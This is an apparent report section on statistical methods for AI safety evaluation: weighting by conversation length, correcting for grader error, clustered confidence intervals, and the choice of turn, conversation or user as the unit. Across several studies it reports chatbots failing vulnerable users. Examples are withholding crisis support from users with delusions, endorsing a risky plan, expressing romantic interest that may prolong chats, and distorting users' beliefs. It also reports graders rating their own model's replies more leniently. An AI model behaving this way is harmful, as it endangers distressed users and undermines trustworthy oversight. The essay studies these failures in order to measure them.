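Matched control conversations keep the length the same and change the content. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani et al., 2026) simulated pairs of 16-turn conversations in which the user became equally distressed but held a delusion in only one of the two. In the last four turns, when the user talked about self-harm or harming others, OLMo-3-7B directed the user to outside support in 37.2% of its replies without the delusion and 8.3% with it. GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended support more often when the user had a delusion. Length can't explain these differences, because it was the same for both conversations in a pair.

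Aquilina and colleagues also varied how quickly the user's distress grew, and found no difference in the average outcome. The most dangerous messages came in the last four turns under every schedule, so this result doesn't show that depth is harmless. The simulated user also reacted to each reply, so conversations that began alike could diverge. Aquilina and colleagues recommend replaying a fixed conversation history as a stronger design for their comparison of prompts.

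*DailySafe* (2026) tests chatbots on 60 pairs of fixed conversations about everyday risks. The conversations in each pair have the same final request, images and earlier replies, and differ in only one user message. In one pair, the user wants to drive into a garage with a clearance of 2.10 m, in a vehicle that is either 2.26 m or 2.00 m tall. GPT-6 Sol supported the user's plan in 17.2% of trials when the history contained a risk and 85.0% when it did not. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figures were 3.3% and 73.3%. Both versions have the same number of turns, so turn number alone would not show in which conversations going ahead was dangerous.

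## Weighting by how long real conversations are

A test in which every conversation lasts 20 turns measures the chance of at least one failure in 20 turns. Most real conversations are much shorter and a few are much longer, so the result isn't the share of real conversations that contain a failure. To estimate that share, a tester has to weight the result for each length by how common the length is. The length-weighted rate, or deployment rate, is:

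deployment rate = Σ *w*(*n*) × *P*(*n*)

Here *w*(*n*) is the share of conversations with *n* turns, *P*(*n*) is the any-failure probability at that length, and Σ is the sum over all lengths.

A company that grades whole conversations from its own traffic can skip the formula and count the conversations that contain a failure. Other testers need the formula because they get the failure probabilities from a test and the conversation lengths from usage data. They also have to assume that the first *n* turns of a test conversation are as likely to contain a failure as a real conversation that ended after *n* turns.

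Suppose the hazard is 0.1% at every turn, and conversations have 1, 3, 10 or 50 turns.

| Turns | Share of conversations | Any-failure probability | Contribution to the deployment rate | Share of failing conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 9% |
| 3 | 30% | 0.30% | 0.09% | 17% |
| 10 | 15% | 1.00% | 0.15% | 28% |
| 50 | 5% | 4.88% | 0.24% | 46% |

The contributions add up to a deployment rate of 0.53%. A one-turn test would give 0.1%, about a fifth of the deployment rate, and a 50-turn test would give 4.9%, about nine times the deployment rate. The longest 5% of conversations account for 46% of the failing conversations and 46% of all turns, so randomly drawn turns often come from long conversations.

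When the hazard is low and constant, the deployment rate is close to the hazard multiplied by the mean length. The mean here is 5.4 turns, so a hazard of 0.1% gives a rate of about 0.54%. At higher hazards, using the mean length overstates the rate. With a hazard of 5%, the full calculation gives 17.4%, while applying the independence formula to a conversation of 5.4 turns gives 24.2%. This happens because a few very long conversations pull up the mean, but each can count as a failed conversation only once.

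*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) projects failures without using conversation lengths, by multiplying a model's failure probability per reply by the number of queries it will receive. In the example, a million conversations contain 5.4 million replies, so if every reply has a 0.1% chance of failing, about 5,400 replies will fail. The deployment rate gives a similar number, about 5,330 failing conversations, but the two projections would diverge if failures clustered in the same conversations.

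### Measured lengths

In public collections of chats, most conversations are short. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a million conversations that people had with 25 models on a free website between April and August 2023. The conversations had a mean length of 2.02 turns. *WILDCHAT* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024) reports a mean of 2.54 turns. About 59% of its conversations had a single turn, and 3.7% had more than ten.

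*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) covers 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude had made public through share links. Their mean length was 4.62 turns and their median was 2, though some ran to hundreds of turns. The median in both older collections was 1.

With a constant hazard of 0.1% per turn, these means imply deployment rates of about 0.20% for LMSYS-Chat-1M, 0.25% for WildChat and at most 0.46% for ShareChat. The choice of usage data can therefore more than double the estimate for the same model.

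Which of two models looks safer can also depend on the length distribution. In *TAF-MED*, Gemini 2.5 Pro failed less often than Llama 4 Maverick on first replies but more often over three turns. If 59% of conversations ended after one turn, as in WildChat, and the rest after three, 55% of Gemini's conversations would contain a failure, compared with 70% of Llama's. Gemini has the lower failure rate whenever more than about 18% of conversations end after the first turn.

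None of the three collections is a random sample of chatbot use. Many visitors to the LMSYS site came to test and compare models, and Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) warn in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* against treating rates from its traffic as base rates for deployed chatbots. WildChat's users got free access in exchange for letting the researchers publish their chats. ShareChat contains only conversations that someone chose to share, and people may share long, successful ones more often than quick questions.

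A site's design also affects conversation length. In an earlier set of 33,000 conversations from the LMSYS site, visitors compared two models and voted for the better one. These conversations averaged only 1.2 turns, and many visitors probably voted after the first pair of answers.

Some tests are based on much longer conversations. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) asked models true-or-false questions at the end of conversations of 1 to 21 turns. It describes 16 turns as an average length, but at most 3.7% of WildChat's conversations were that long. An experiment on the effect of length can reasonably use long conversations, but the paper's 16-turn result doesn't describe a typical chat.

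### Different figures for the same chats

Published conversation lengths can differ even for the same collection, and filtering explains some small gaps. The English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, which Zeng and colleagues used, has 777,453 conversations and 1,498,473 turns, a mean of 1.93 turns per conversation, compared with 2.02 for the full collection.

A collection can also change as it grows. Yan and colleagues list a larger WildChat release, with 3.2 million conversations averaging only 1.61 turns. If it includes all of the first release, the added conversations average about 1.2 turns. The average user message also grew from 296 to 1,993 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Both changes suggest that people had begun to use the service differently, perhaps submitting long documents or automated requests.

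Measuring conversation length also requires deciding which turns belong together. WildChat's software stored each turn in a separate record with the earlier text, and Zhao and colleagues joined the turns by matching that text, IP addresses and browser details. A missed match could split one conversation into two shorter ones.

Reported lengths also differ because papers count turns differently. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) count each message as a turn in *ThoughtTrace*, so they report a median of 2 for WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, where Yan and colleagues report 1. Their own collection has a median of 8 messages, or four exchanges. The participants were recruited, had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and also wrote down their thoughts about the messages, so these lengths are weak evidence of how long unprompted conversations are.

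The largest discrepancy concerns ShareChat. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) reports a median length of 3 for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and 1 for Perplexity in a comparison of platforms from November 2026. Yan and colleagues had reported medians of 2 for ChatGPT and 1 for Gemini, Grok and Perplexity.

Biswas and Lin count pairs, each made up of a chatbot's reply and the user's next message. A chat with one exchange has no such pair, so their data include only chats in which the user wrote back at least once. A chat normally has one more turn than it has pairs, so their medians correspond to two turns for Perplexity and four for the others.

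| Platform | Mean turns (Yan and colleagues) | Median turns (Yan and colleagues) | Mean pairs (Biswas and Lin) | Median pairs (Biswas and Lin) | Share of one-turn chats that would reconcile the means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 5.28 | 2 | 7.5 | 3 | 43% |
| Gemini | 4.92 | 1 | 11.2 | 3 | 65% |
| Grok | 3.69 | 1 | 6.2 | 3 | 57% |
| Perplexity | 1.41 | 1 | 1.6 | 1 | 74% |

For Gemini, a mean of 11.2 pairs is about 12.2 turns. If 65% of all Gemini chats had one turn and the other 35% averaged 12.2, the overall mean would be 4.92, which matches Yan and colleagues' figure. The calculated share of one-turn chats is below half only for ChatGPT, which is also the only platform in the table with a median above 1 in Yan and colleagues' data. The two sets of figures are therefore compatible, and the missing one-turn chats can explain most of the gap. Biswas and Lin also kept only English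 exchanges, so the figures need not match exactly.

To calculate a failure rate over all conversations, a tester should use lengths that include one-turn chats. Treating Biswas and Lin's figures as ordinary turn counts would omit these chats, which are the shortest and safest, and undercount the turns in the rest.

### Simulated and real customers

A company can check its test against its own real conversations. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) did this in *Screen Before You Serve* for a chatbot that answers questions about card deliveries at Nubank, a financial company with customers in Brazil. They compared 4,000 real conversations with 1,000 in which a model played the customer, spread evenly over four versions of the chatbot.

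The real conversations had a median of 3 customer turns and a 95th percentile of 10, and 24.3% had only one turn. The simulated conversations had a median of 6 and were capped at 8, which 25.2% of them reached. If each turn had a 1% chance of failure, a conversation of median length would have a 3.0% chance of at least one failure in real use and a 5.9% chance in the simulation.

Reweighting can correct part of this mismatch. Each group's weight is its share of real conversations divided by its share of simulated ones.

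| Customer turns | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 36.8% | 16.4% | 2.24 |
| 3–5 | 39.2% | 28.6% | 1.37 |
| 6–7 | 13.4% | 29.8% | 0.45 |
| 8 or more | 10.6% | 25.2% | 0.42 |

A failure in a simulated conversation of one or two turns would then count about five times as much as one in a conversation that reached the cap. But simulated and real conversations in the last group aren't comparable, because the simulated ones all stopped at turn 8. At least 5% of the real conversations lasted ten turns or more, and weighting can't show what happens after turn 8.

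Simulated customers also wrote a median of 111 words per conversation, compared with 19 for real customers, a much larger gap than the difference in number of turns would suggest. A simulated customer who explains everything in detail may be easier or harder to help than a real one who types a few words.

The failure scores suggest that these other differences matter. Alcobaça and colleagues had a model apply five pass-or-fail checks to each conversation, such as whether the chatbot handled a card replacement correctly and whether its replies were concise.

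| Chatbot version | Checks failed, real conversations | Checks failed, simulated conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.8% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 43.7% | 55.6% |
| 3 | 36.3% | 33.8% |
| 4 | 29.7% | 30.3% |

The simulated scores were lower for two of the four versions, but they should have been higher for all four if longer conversations simply gave the chatbot more chances to fail. Matching the lengths might therefore leave much of the discrepancy, or widen it for some versions.

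The simulation correctly identified the best and worst versions but swapped the other two. Alcobaça and colleagues use it to choose which versions to try on real customers, and they argue that this doesn't require an exact copy of real traffic. A distortion that affects all versions alike does little harm to that choice, but it would matter much more to someone estimating how many customers would encounter a failure.

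### Lengths of risky conversations

Weighting by the length distribution of all chats can badly underestimate the deployment rate for one kind of harm, because people may discuss a risky subject at much greater length than other subjects. Suppose 1% of conversations concern such a subject, with a 1% chance of failure at each turn, and the rest carry no risk. If the risky conversations last two turns, 0.02% of all conversations contain a failure. If they last 40 turns, 0.33% do, about 17 times as many. The overall length distribution is nearly the same in both cases, because so few conversations are risky.

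Conversations involving delusions can be that long. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using a chatbot. Their 4,761 conversations had a median of 14 messages, or about 7 turns, and a mean of about 82 messages, or 41 turns. These people are not a representative sample, and long use may be one reason they came to the researchers' attention. Still, a safety test for delusions that used WildChat's conversation lengths would consist mostly of conversations unlike theirs.

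Use of companion chatbots is even more uneven. *RealCompanion* (2026) contains logs from ten people, with 115 to 12,627 turns each, and two of them account for 73% of the turns. These are totals per person over days or months, not lengths of single conversations. If someone chats in the same thread for months, the any-failure probability depends heavily on whether the tester treats the thread as one conversation or splits it by day.

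Some risky material comes early in a conversation. In Zeng and colleagues' data, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 4.03% of users' first messages and 3.25% of later ones. Some people open with a sexual or hostile request and may leave soon afterwards. A tester should therefore measure lengths separately for each kind of risky conversation, calculate a deployment rate for each kind, and weight those rates by how common each kind is.

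### Lengths that depend on the model

Replacing a model can change how long people keep chatting. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models. Traffic at the companies supplying the models sometimes slowed the answers, whatever their content. Each doubling of the wait for the first exchange lowered the chance of a second question by 1.3 percentage points, from a base of a little over 20%. Among 4.4 million WildChat replies, slower ones also made users less likely to continue.

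A slower model could thus have a lower deployment rate only because people give up on it sooner. The effect of waiting is small, but what a chatbot writes might affect conversation length more. In Moore and colleagues' logs, conversations continued on average more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. This is a correlation, and people who were already deeply involved may have both written such messages and stayed longer. But if a chatbot's expressions of romantic interest do keep people talking, they also give it more chances to fail.

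Suppose model A has a hazard of 0.10% per turn and an average conversation of 3 turns, while model B has a hazard of 0.08% and an average of 5. About 0.3% of A's conversations and 0.4% of B's would contain a failure. If both had the same distribution of conversation lengths, B would have about a fifth fewer failing conversations than A. A common distribution is better for comparing the quality of the replies, and demographers make a similar adjustment when they compare death rates in countries with different age structures. Each model's own distribution is better for forecasting how many conversations will contain a failure, although informative censoring can still bias the forecast.

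### Turns beyond the end of the test

Real conversations can be longer than any practical test. In the worked example, a ten-turn test would cover the full length of 95% of conversations. If the longest 5% are as risky as the others in their first ten turns, their any-failure probability is at least 1.0%, the value measured over those ten turns, and at most 100%. The deployment rate is therefore between 0.34% and 5.3%.

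To get a narrower range, the tester has to assume something about the hazard after turn 10. If it stays at 0.1%, the deployment rate is 0.53%. If it rises to 0.5%, 19% of the 50-turn conversations contain a failure, and the deployment rate is 1.24%. The ten-turn test would give the same results in both cases. Late rises do occur, as in Bogdanov and colleagues' marshmallow test.

The 3.7% of WildChat conversations that exceed ten turns leave a similar gap. They could raise the deployment rate by as much as 3.7 percentage points, almost 15 times the 0.25% that a constant hazard of 0.1% per turn would imply for the whole collection. When failures are rare, a small share of untested long conversations can therefore add more to the deployment rate than all the conversations the test covers.

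A tester can reduce this uncertainty without making every conversation longer. In a sample of 1,000 conversations with the lengths in the worked example, only 50 would have 50 turns, and on average between two and three of those would contain a failure. The tester could run 300 of these long conversations instead of 50 and still give them a combined weight of 5% in the deployment rate.

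## Grader mistakes and sampling error

A grader's mistakes accumulate over a conversation just as failures do. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of good replies, and each mistake is independent of the others. A chatbot that never fails would then have a measured per-turn failure rate of 1% and a measured any-failure probability over 20 turns of 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. The grader would have to wrongly flag fewer than about one good reply in 2,000 to keep that probability below 1%.

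A grader is less likely to overlook a failed conversation that contains several failures, because flagging any one of them is enough to count the conversation as failed. If the grader has a 10% chance of missing each failure, independently of the others, it overlooks on average 10% of conversations with one failure but only 0.1% of those with three.

A grader's mistakes may also cluster. If it misunderstands the user's situation at the start, it may misjudge every reply that follows. False flags then affect fewer conversations, but more failing conversations go unflagged.

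### Correcting for known error rates

A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of acceptable replies that it passes. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the flagged share combines the failures the grader catches with the good replies it wrongly flags:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

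Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and was meant for disease screening:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The grader's error rates must be measured on the same unit, replies or conversations, as the flagged share. Suppose 5% of 20-turn conversations contain one failure and the rest contain none, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99% on single replies. If its mistakes are independent, it flags 18.2% of clean conversations and 91.7% of failing ones, or 21.9% of all conversations. Using those conversation-level error rates in the formula recovers the true 5%. Using the reply-level 90% and 99% gives 23.5%, which is further from 5% than the uncorrected 21.9%.

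Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, had this problem with the automated checks on a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. The checks caught about 20% of the recurring types of problem that human reviewers found. The formula requires the share of individual failures caught, which could be quite different from 20%, so Zhang and colleagues treat their corrected rates only as rough illustrations.

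Estimating sensitivity requires people to label replies that the grader passed as well as those it flagged. For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), a researcher read 128 conversations that the grader had labelled high-risk and found a concrete fault in each. This is good evidence that few of the high-risk labels were false alarms, but it doesn't show how many risky replies the grader missed.

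The correction also needs enough labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated specificity on one dataset from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable when the denominator is small. When it is zero, the grader flags good and bad replies equally often, so its flags contain no information about the true rate.

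### How much of the conversation the grader reads

In one *TAF-MED* conversation, a user with a tooth infection spreading into the neck promises to take whatever antibiotic the chatbot names. The user then asks, "hypothetically", which antibiotic treats such an infection. A list of antibiotics would look like textbook information on its own, but the user's earlier promise makes it a failure. The grader, GPT-4o, therefore read the conversation up to the reply it was judging.

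Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave the grader a description of the scenario instead of the conversation history, so that a model's earlier behavior would not influence the judgment of its current reply. This helps keep the verdicts separate, but the grader can't detect when a reply contradicts or builds on an earlier one. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* gave its grader the last five turns, a compromise between giving no history and giving all of it.

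A grader that reads the whole transcript can give one verdict per conversation, so its false flags do not accumulate across turns. But it may judge early replies with hindsight. *DailySafe* forbids using later evidence to mark an earlier reply unsafe. It also still counts unsafe advice as unsafe after a later correction.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) has the grader read the whole conversation but score only the last reply, because that is the one the user is left with. This also avoids compounding the grader's mistakes, but it can't give the probability that at least one reply fails. Clinicians also labeled individual turns, but those labels were too unreliable to use. On last replies, the clinicians' agreement was 0.64 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *TAF-MED*'s physicians reached 0.86 on single replies, perhaps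 because it's easier to tell whether a reply recommends a drug than whether it adequately supports someone in a crisis.

Seeing the whole transcript doesn't help a grader score faults that the rubric doesn't cover. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the grader noted a suspected fault in 125 of 220 conversations. Most of the notes concerned order confirmations or the contents of the cart, but the rubric covered only the customer's intent, brand voice and personalization. None of the 125 conversations counted as a failure, because the final pass-or-fail check ignored the grader's scores.

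Scoring each exchange in isolation can still give similar overall results. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, present SIM-VAIL, a test in which a model plays users with psychiatric vulnerabilities such as mania or depression. They ran 810 conversations of at most ten turns each with nine chatbots.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each of the 6,329 exchanges on 13 aspects of mental-health risk, seeing only one user message and its reply at a time. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the whole conversations. Together they produced 82,277 turn-level ratings and 10,530 conversation-level ratings. A conversation's average turn score correlated with its overall score at 0.87.

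Per-turn scores can therefore roughly sort these conversations from safer to riskier. Some of the agreement may come from large differences between the chatbots, so the correlation could be lower among conversations with a single model. The two methods could also count different numbers of failures despite the correlation. If every per-turn score were two points lower, the correlation would still be 0.87, but fewer replies would reach a fixed cut-off for failure.

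Averages can also hide a single bad reply. On SIM-VAIL's scale of 1 to 10, nine replies that score 1 and one that scores 10 average 1.9. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for testing chatbots, by default scores a conversation by its worst turn. This is closer to an any-failure measure, but one grader mistake can decide the result.

The correlation doesn't test whether earlier context would change the verdict on a particular reply. Mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and because different graders scored the exchanges and the whole conversations, any disagreement is hard to interpret. Weilnhammer and colleagues also had 27 doctors rate single exchanges, and their ratings correlated at 0.49 with the grader's and 0.41 with one another. But the doctors didn't see the earlier turns either, so they could have missed the same things as the grader.

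In *Safe for Whom?* (2025), graders who knew a user's circumstances found risks that graders without that information missed, especially for highly vulnerable users. This gives some reason to expect that context matters. A direct test for SIM-VAIL would have the same grader score each reply with and without the conversation history, then have clinicians who have read the history judge the replies where the scores differ.

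### The physicians' check of TAF-MED

Two physicians independently labelled 400 *TAF-MED* conversations, 50 from each model, without knowing which model had written them or how GPT-4o had labelled them. They then settled their disagreements together. Their final labels can be compared with GPT-4o's at several levels.

| Outcome | Physicians' count | Grader's count | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
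| Unsafe reply (of 1,200) | 582 | 541 | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Any unsafe reply in the conversation (of 400) | 282 | 264 | 92.2% | 96.6% |
| Collapse: safe first reply, unsafe later (of 400) | 175 | 163 | 87.4% | 95.6% |
| Two safe replies, then an unsafe one (of 400) | 11 | 11 | 63.6% | 99.0% |

The grader is less reliable for outcomes that depend on a particular sequence of replies, because a mistake on any one reply can change the result. The grader and the physicians each counted 11 conversations with two safe replies followed by an unsafe one, but only seven were the same. The grader's total was correct only because it wrongly included as many conversations as it missed, four of each.

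The grader wrongly flagged 1.6% of acceptable replies and 3.4% of clean conversations. If its mistakes were independent, the rate for clean conversations would be 4.8% over three turns. The grader wrongly flagged only four conversations, so the gap between 3.4% and 4.8% could easily be due to chance.

Missed failures were more concentrated. If the grader had missed each failure independently with an 8.8% chance, it would have missed at most about 12 of the 282 failing conversations, but it missed 22. Many of its mistakes involved the middle category, "leaky". Of the 51 unsafe replies it missed, it labelled 34 leaky, and eight of its ten false flags were on replies that the physicians considered leaky.

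The Rogan–Gladen correction raises the per-turn failure rate from 47.5% to 51.2% using the grader's reply-level error rates, and the any-failure probability from 71.6% to 76.8% using its conversation-level error rates. Using the reply-level error rates for the any-failure probability would give 78.1%. The difference is small because these conversations have only three turns.

The correction assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for all the conversations it covers. In *TAF-MED*, the grader's sensitivity to failing conversations ranged from 80% for Grok 4.3 (12 of 15) to 100% for Gemini 2.5 Pro (50 of 50). Grok's failing conversations contained about 1.5 failures on average and Gemini's about 2.1, so the grader had fewer chances to catch each of Grok's. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that graders gave milder scores to replies written by the same model as themselves, which can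 also make error rates differ between models.

Such differences can change a ranking. In the physicians' sample, the grader found at least one failure in 84% of Llama 4 Maverick's conversations and 82% of DeepSeek v4 Pro's. The physicians found at least one in 84% of Llama's and 92% of DeepSeek's. Fifty conversations per model are too few to show which model is safer, but the disagreement makes Llama's higher any-failure probability in the full results weak evidence that Llama is worse.

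### Conversations as the sample

Even with a perfect grader, a different sample of conversations would give a somewhat different failure rate. The usual formula for this sampling error assumes that observations are independent. Because failures cluster, ten replies from one conversation provide less information than ten from separate conversations. If every conversation has *m* turns, and failures on two turns of the same conversation have an average correlation of *ρ*, then:

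design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

The design effect is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance of the per-turn rate. The effective sample size is the number of replies divided by the design effect.

Suppose a test has 200 conversations of ten turns each, a failure rate of 5% and a correlation of 0.3 between replies in the same conversation. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7, so the 2,000 replies give about as much information as 540 independent ones. The 95% confidence interval is 3.2% to 6.8%, instead of the 4.0% to 6.0% from the usual formula. Adding conversations would narrow the interval much more than lengthening them, because at this correlation a conversation of any length gives no more information than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, independent replies.

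In *TAF-MED*, the counts for Claude Opus 4.6 imply a correlation of about 0.33 and a design effect of 1.67. The 1,500 replies therefore give about as much information as 900 independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for *clustered standard errors* that also works when clusters differ in size. It adds a term to the usual variance for every pair of answers in the same cluster, which is positive if both answers are above average or both are below. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual one, a design effect of about 9.3. On two other tests, it was 1.10 and 1.88 times the usual one. The clusters in these tests are groups of exam questions. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) applied the same idea to conversations with three answers each, and most of its standard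 errors for how far models mirrored their users also grew.

A tester can also resample whole conversations, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does with any kind of cluster. For the test above, the tester would draw 200 conversations at random from the original 200, allowing repeats and keeping every turn of each one, and then recalculate the failure rate. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. The same procedure works for any-failure probabilities and hazards.

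Sometimes the cluster is larger than a conversation. A hard scenario in *TAF-MED* may be hard for all eight models, so the researchers resampled scenarios, keeping all eight conversations for each one. Resampling can also be unreliable when there are few clusters. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals, including clustered ones, do poorly with fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends Bayesian methods instead.

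A confidence interval should also reflect uncertainty about the grader's error rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which studied reviews of scientific papers, did this by redrawing the grader's sensitivity and specificity each time it resampled the papers. For *TAF-MED*, the published 95% interval for the any-failure probability is 70.3% to 72.8%. An approximate calculation that corrects for the grader's mistakes and includes this uncertainty gives 74% to 80%. The interval is wider mostly because the grader's sensitivity was estimated from only 282 failing conversations.

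### When no failures appear

If a test finds no failures in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. This is called the *rule of three*. It follows from the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n*.

Suppose none of the 200 ten-turn conversations contains a failure. The upper limit for the probability that a conversation contains any failure is then 3/200, or 1.5%. The upper limit for the per-turn rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, but only if replies are independent. If failing conversations failed on every turn, the per-turn rate could also be as high as 1.5%. A tester who has seen no failures can't estimate how strongly they cluster, so 1.5% is the safer limit for both measures. To show that fewer than 0.1% of conversations contain a failure, a tester would need about 3,000 conversations with no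 failures.

These limits assume that the grader catches every failure. If it catches 92% of failing conversations, as in *TAF-MED*, the limit rises from 1.5% to 1.6%, and if it catches 20%, the limit rises to 7.5%. In one set of 100 conversations, the final check in Zhang and colleagues' system flagged nothing, although human reviewers found 23 defects. By the rule of three, its sensitivity to such defects could be from zero to 13%. If its sensitivity is zero, no number of unflagged conversations can put a limit on the failure rate.

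## Which unit suits which harm

Even with a perfect grader, a tester has to decide whether to report failures per turn, per conversation or per user, and each unit suits some harms better than others. A single reply that gives a dangerous dose can cause harm, whereas dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop.

### Counting conversations

Measuring failures per conversation makes sense if one bad reply can be enough to cause harm and if people go through whole conversations rather than replies drawn at random. The per-conversation rate then measures what matters to a user, which is whether any reply in the conversation failed. For example, if someone takes a dangerous dose after the fourth of twenty replies, the other nineteen don't help them, even if they were all good.

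Many failures are too minor to cause harm by themselves. If any failure makes a whole conversation count as failed, a wrong date for a battle counts as much as dangerous dosing advice, and a long chat will probably contain a few minor mistakes. A tester can instead fail only replies bad enough to cause harm on their own. The any-failure probability then has a clear meaning, but it no longer covers harm that builds up from smaller failures.

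A per-conversation failure rate also depends on where a conversation ends. Suppose someone asks 20 unrelated medical questions, each with an independent 0.1% chance of a dangerous answer. The failure rate per conversation is 2.0% if they ask all the questions in one thread, but 0.1% if they start a new thread for each. Their chance of getting at least one dangerous answer is 2.0% either way, so a company could improve its figures by encouraging people to start new chats, without making anyone safer. Comparing chatbots over the same number of turns removes this advantage.

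Conversations are the better unit for omissions. A chatbot should give a suicidal user a crisis line number at some point, but it doesn't need to do so in every reply. A per-turn count would either fail many acceptable replies or miss conversations in which the chatbot never gave the number. For omissions, one good reply is enough for a conversation to pass, whereas usually one bad reply is enough for it to fail.

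Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, applied this kind of rule to Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. They searched 20,000 real conversations for ones in which a user mentioned suicide or self-injury and received no crisis resources from either the chatbot or a separate safety banner. They found three, all about self-injury. That is 0.015% of all conversations, or 0.38% of those that a grader model had flagged as possibly risky. The two rates differ 25-fold only because they have different denominators. Clinicians reviewed only conversations that the grader had flagged and Ash's own risk detector had missed, so the researchers treat the result as a lower bound.

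A figure described as a share of dialogues can depend on a single reply in each dialogue. UA.News' *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help* reports that chatbots recognized a user's distress but offered no resources in about 35% of the dialogues in DistressBench. DistressBench scores only the last reply, so a hotline number given earlier might not count.

### Counting turns

A model writes one reply at a time, based on the conversation so far. The argument for measuring failures per turn is that developers make a model safer by changing those replies, so they need a measure that depends on the replies and not on how long people chat. The chance that a conversation contains at least one failure rises with every extra turn, even if the replies are no worse. If each reply has a 1% chance of failing, the per-turn rate is 1% whether conversations last five turns or fifty.

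Developers control more than the next reply, though. OpenAI encourages teenagers to take a break when they have used ChatGPT for a long time. When Ash's detector confirms a suicide risk, Ash monitors safety more closely for up to five turns. Such measures can change how long a conversation lasts or what happens after a warning sign, and a per-turn rate may not show their full effect. But a company that supplies a model for other firms' chatbots may have no say over breaks, banners or length limits. The argument for a per-turn rate is stronger for that company because it mainly controls the replies.

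A more serious objection to the per-turn rate is that extra harmless turns lower it, even if users get just as many dangerous answers. Suppose 100 users each ask a chatbot five questions, and 10 of the 500 answers are dangerous, a per-turn rate of 2%. If a new version asks a clarifying question before every answer but still gives 10 dangerous answers, it produces 1,000 replies and the rate falls to 1%.

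The choice of unit also matters within a single reply, because a model's error rate can fall much more per claim than per response. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but that its responses contained a factual error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributes the difference to GPT-5.5 making more claims per response. If "23% more likely to be correct" means 23% fewer false claims, and errors are rare and scattered, about 26% more claims per response would explain it. The 23% figure therefore overstates the benefit to someone who reads the whole response.

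A tester can limit dilution by giving both models the same user messages and the same number of turns. The per-turn rate is then a fair way to compare them. It is still a poor guide to how many people will encounter a failure, because that also depends on how failures cluster and how long conversations last.

### Counting users over time

Some harms may develop over many chats, none of them alarming by itself, so a count of bad conversations can miss them. Such a count also can't distinguish thirty people who each have one bad chat from one person who has thirty. Both are reasons to count the people affected over a fixed period, such as a week or a year.

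In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) study what they call disempowerment, in which a chatbot distorts a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They argue that single instances may seem innocuous but that repeated ones compound, because someone who acts on distorted beliefs may end up in situations shaped by them. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because, for privacy reasons, they could analyze only single chat transcripts.

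Without user data, the range of possible per-user rates is very wide. Sharma and colleagues found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations with Claude. Suppose every user had 20 conversations a week. If the bad conversations were spread randomly across users, 1.5% of users would have at least one in a week, and 54% would over 50 weeks. If instead the same users were affected in every conversation, the share would be 0.08% over either period.

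Counting users who have at least one bad chat doesn't measure accumulation either. Over a year, someone with one bad chat would count the same as someone with 200. To measure accumulation, a company would have to count bad chats per user and report, for example, the share of users with more than ten.

Per-user rates also rise with use. If one chatbot's users talk to it twice as often as another's, they have more chances to encounter a failure, even if the replies are equally good. This makes per-user rates misleading for comparing models. It is less of a problem when estimating how many people are affected, because heavy use contributes to that number.

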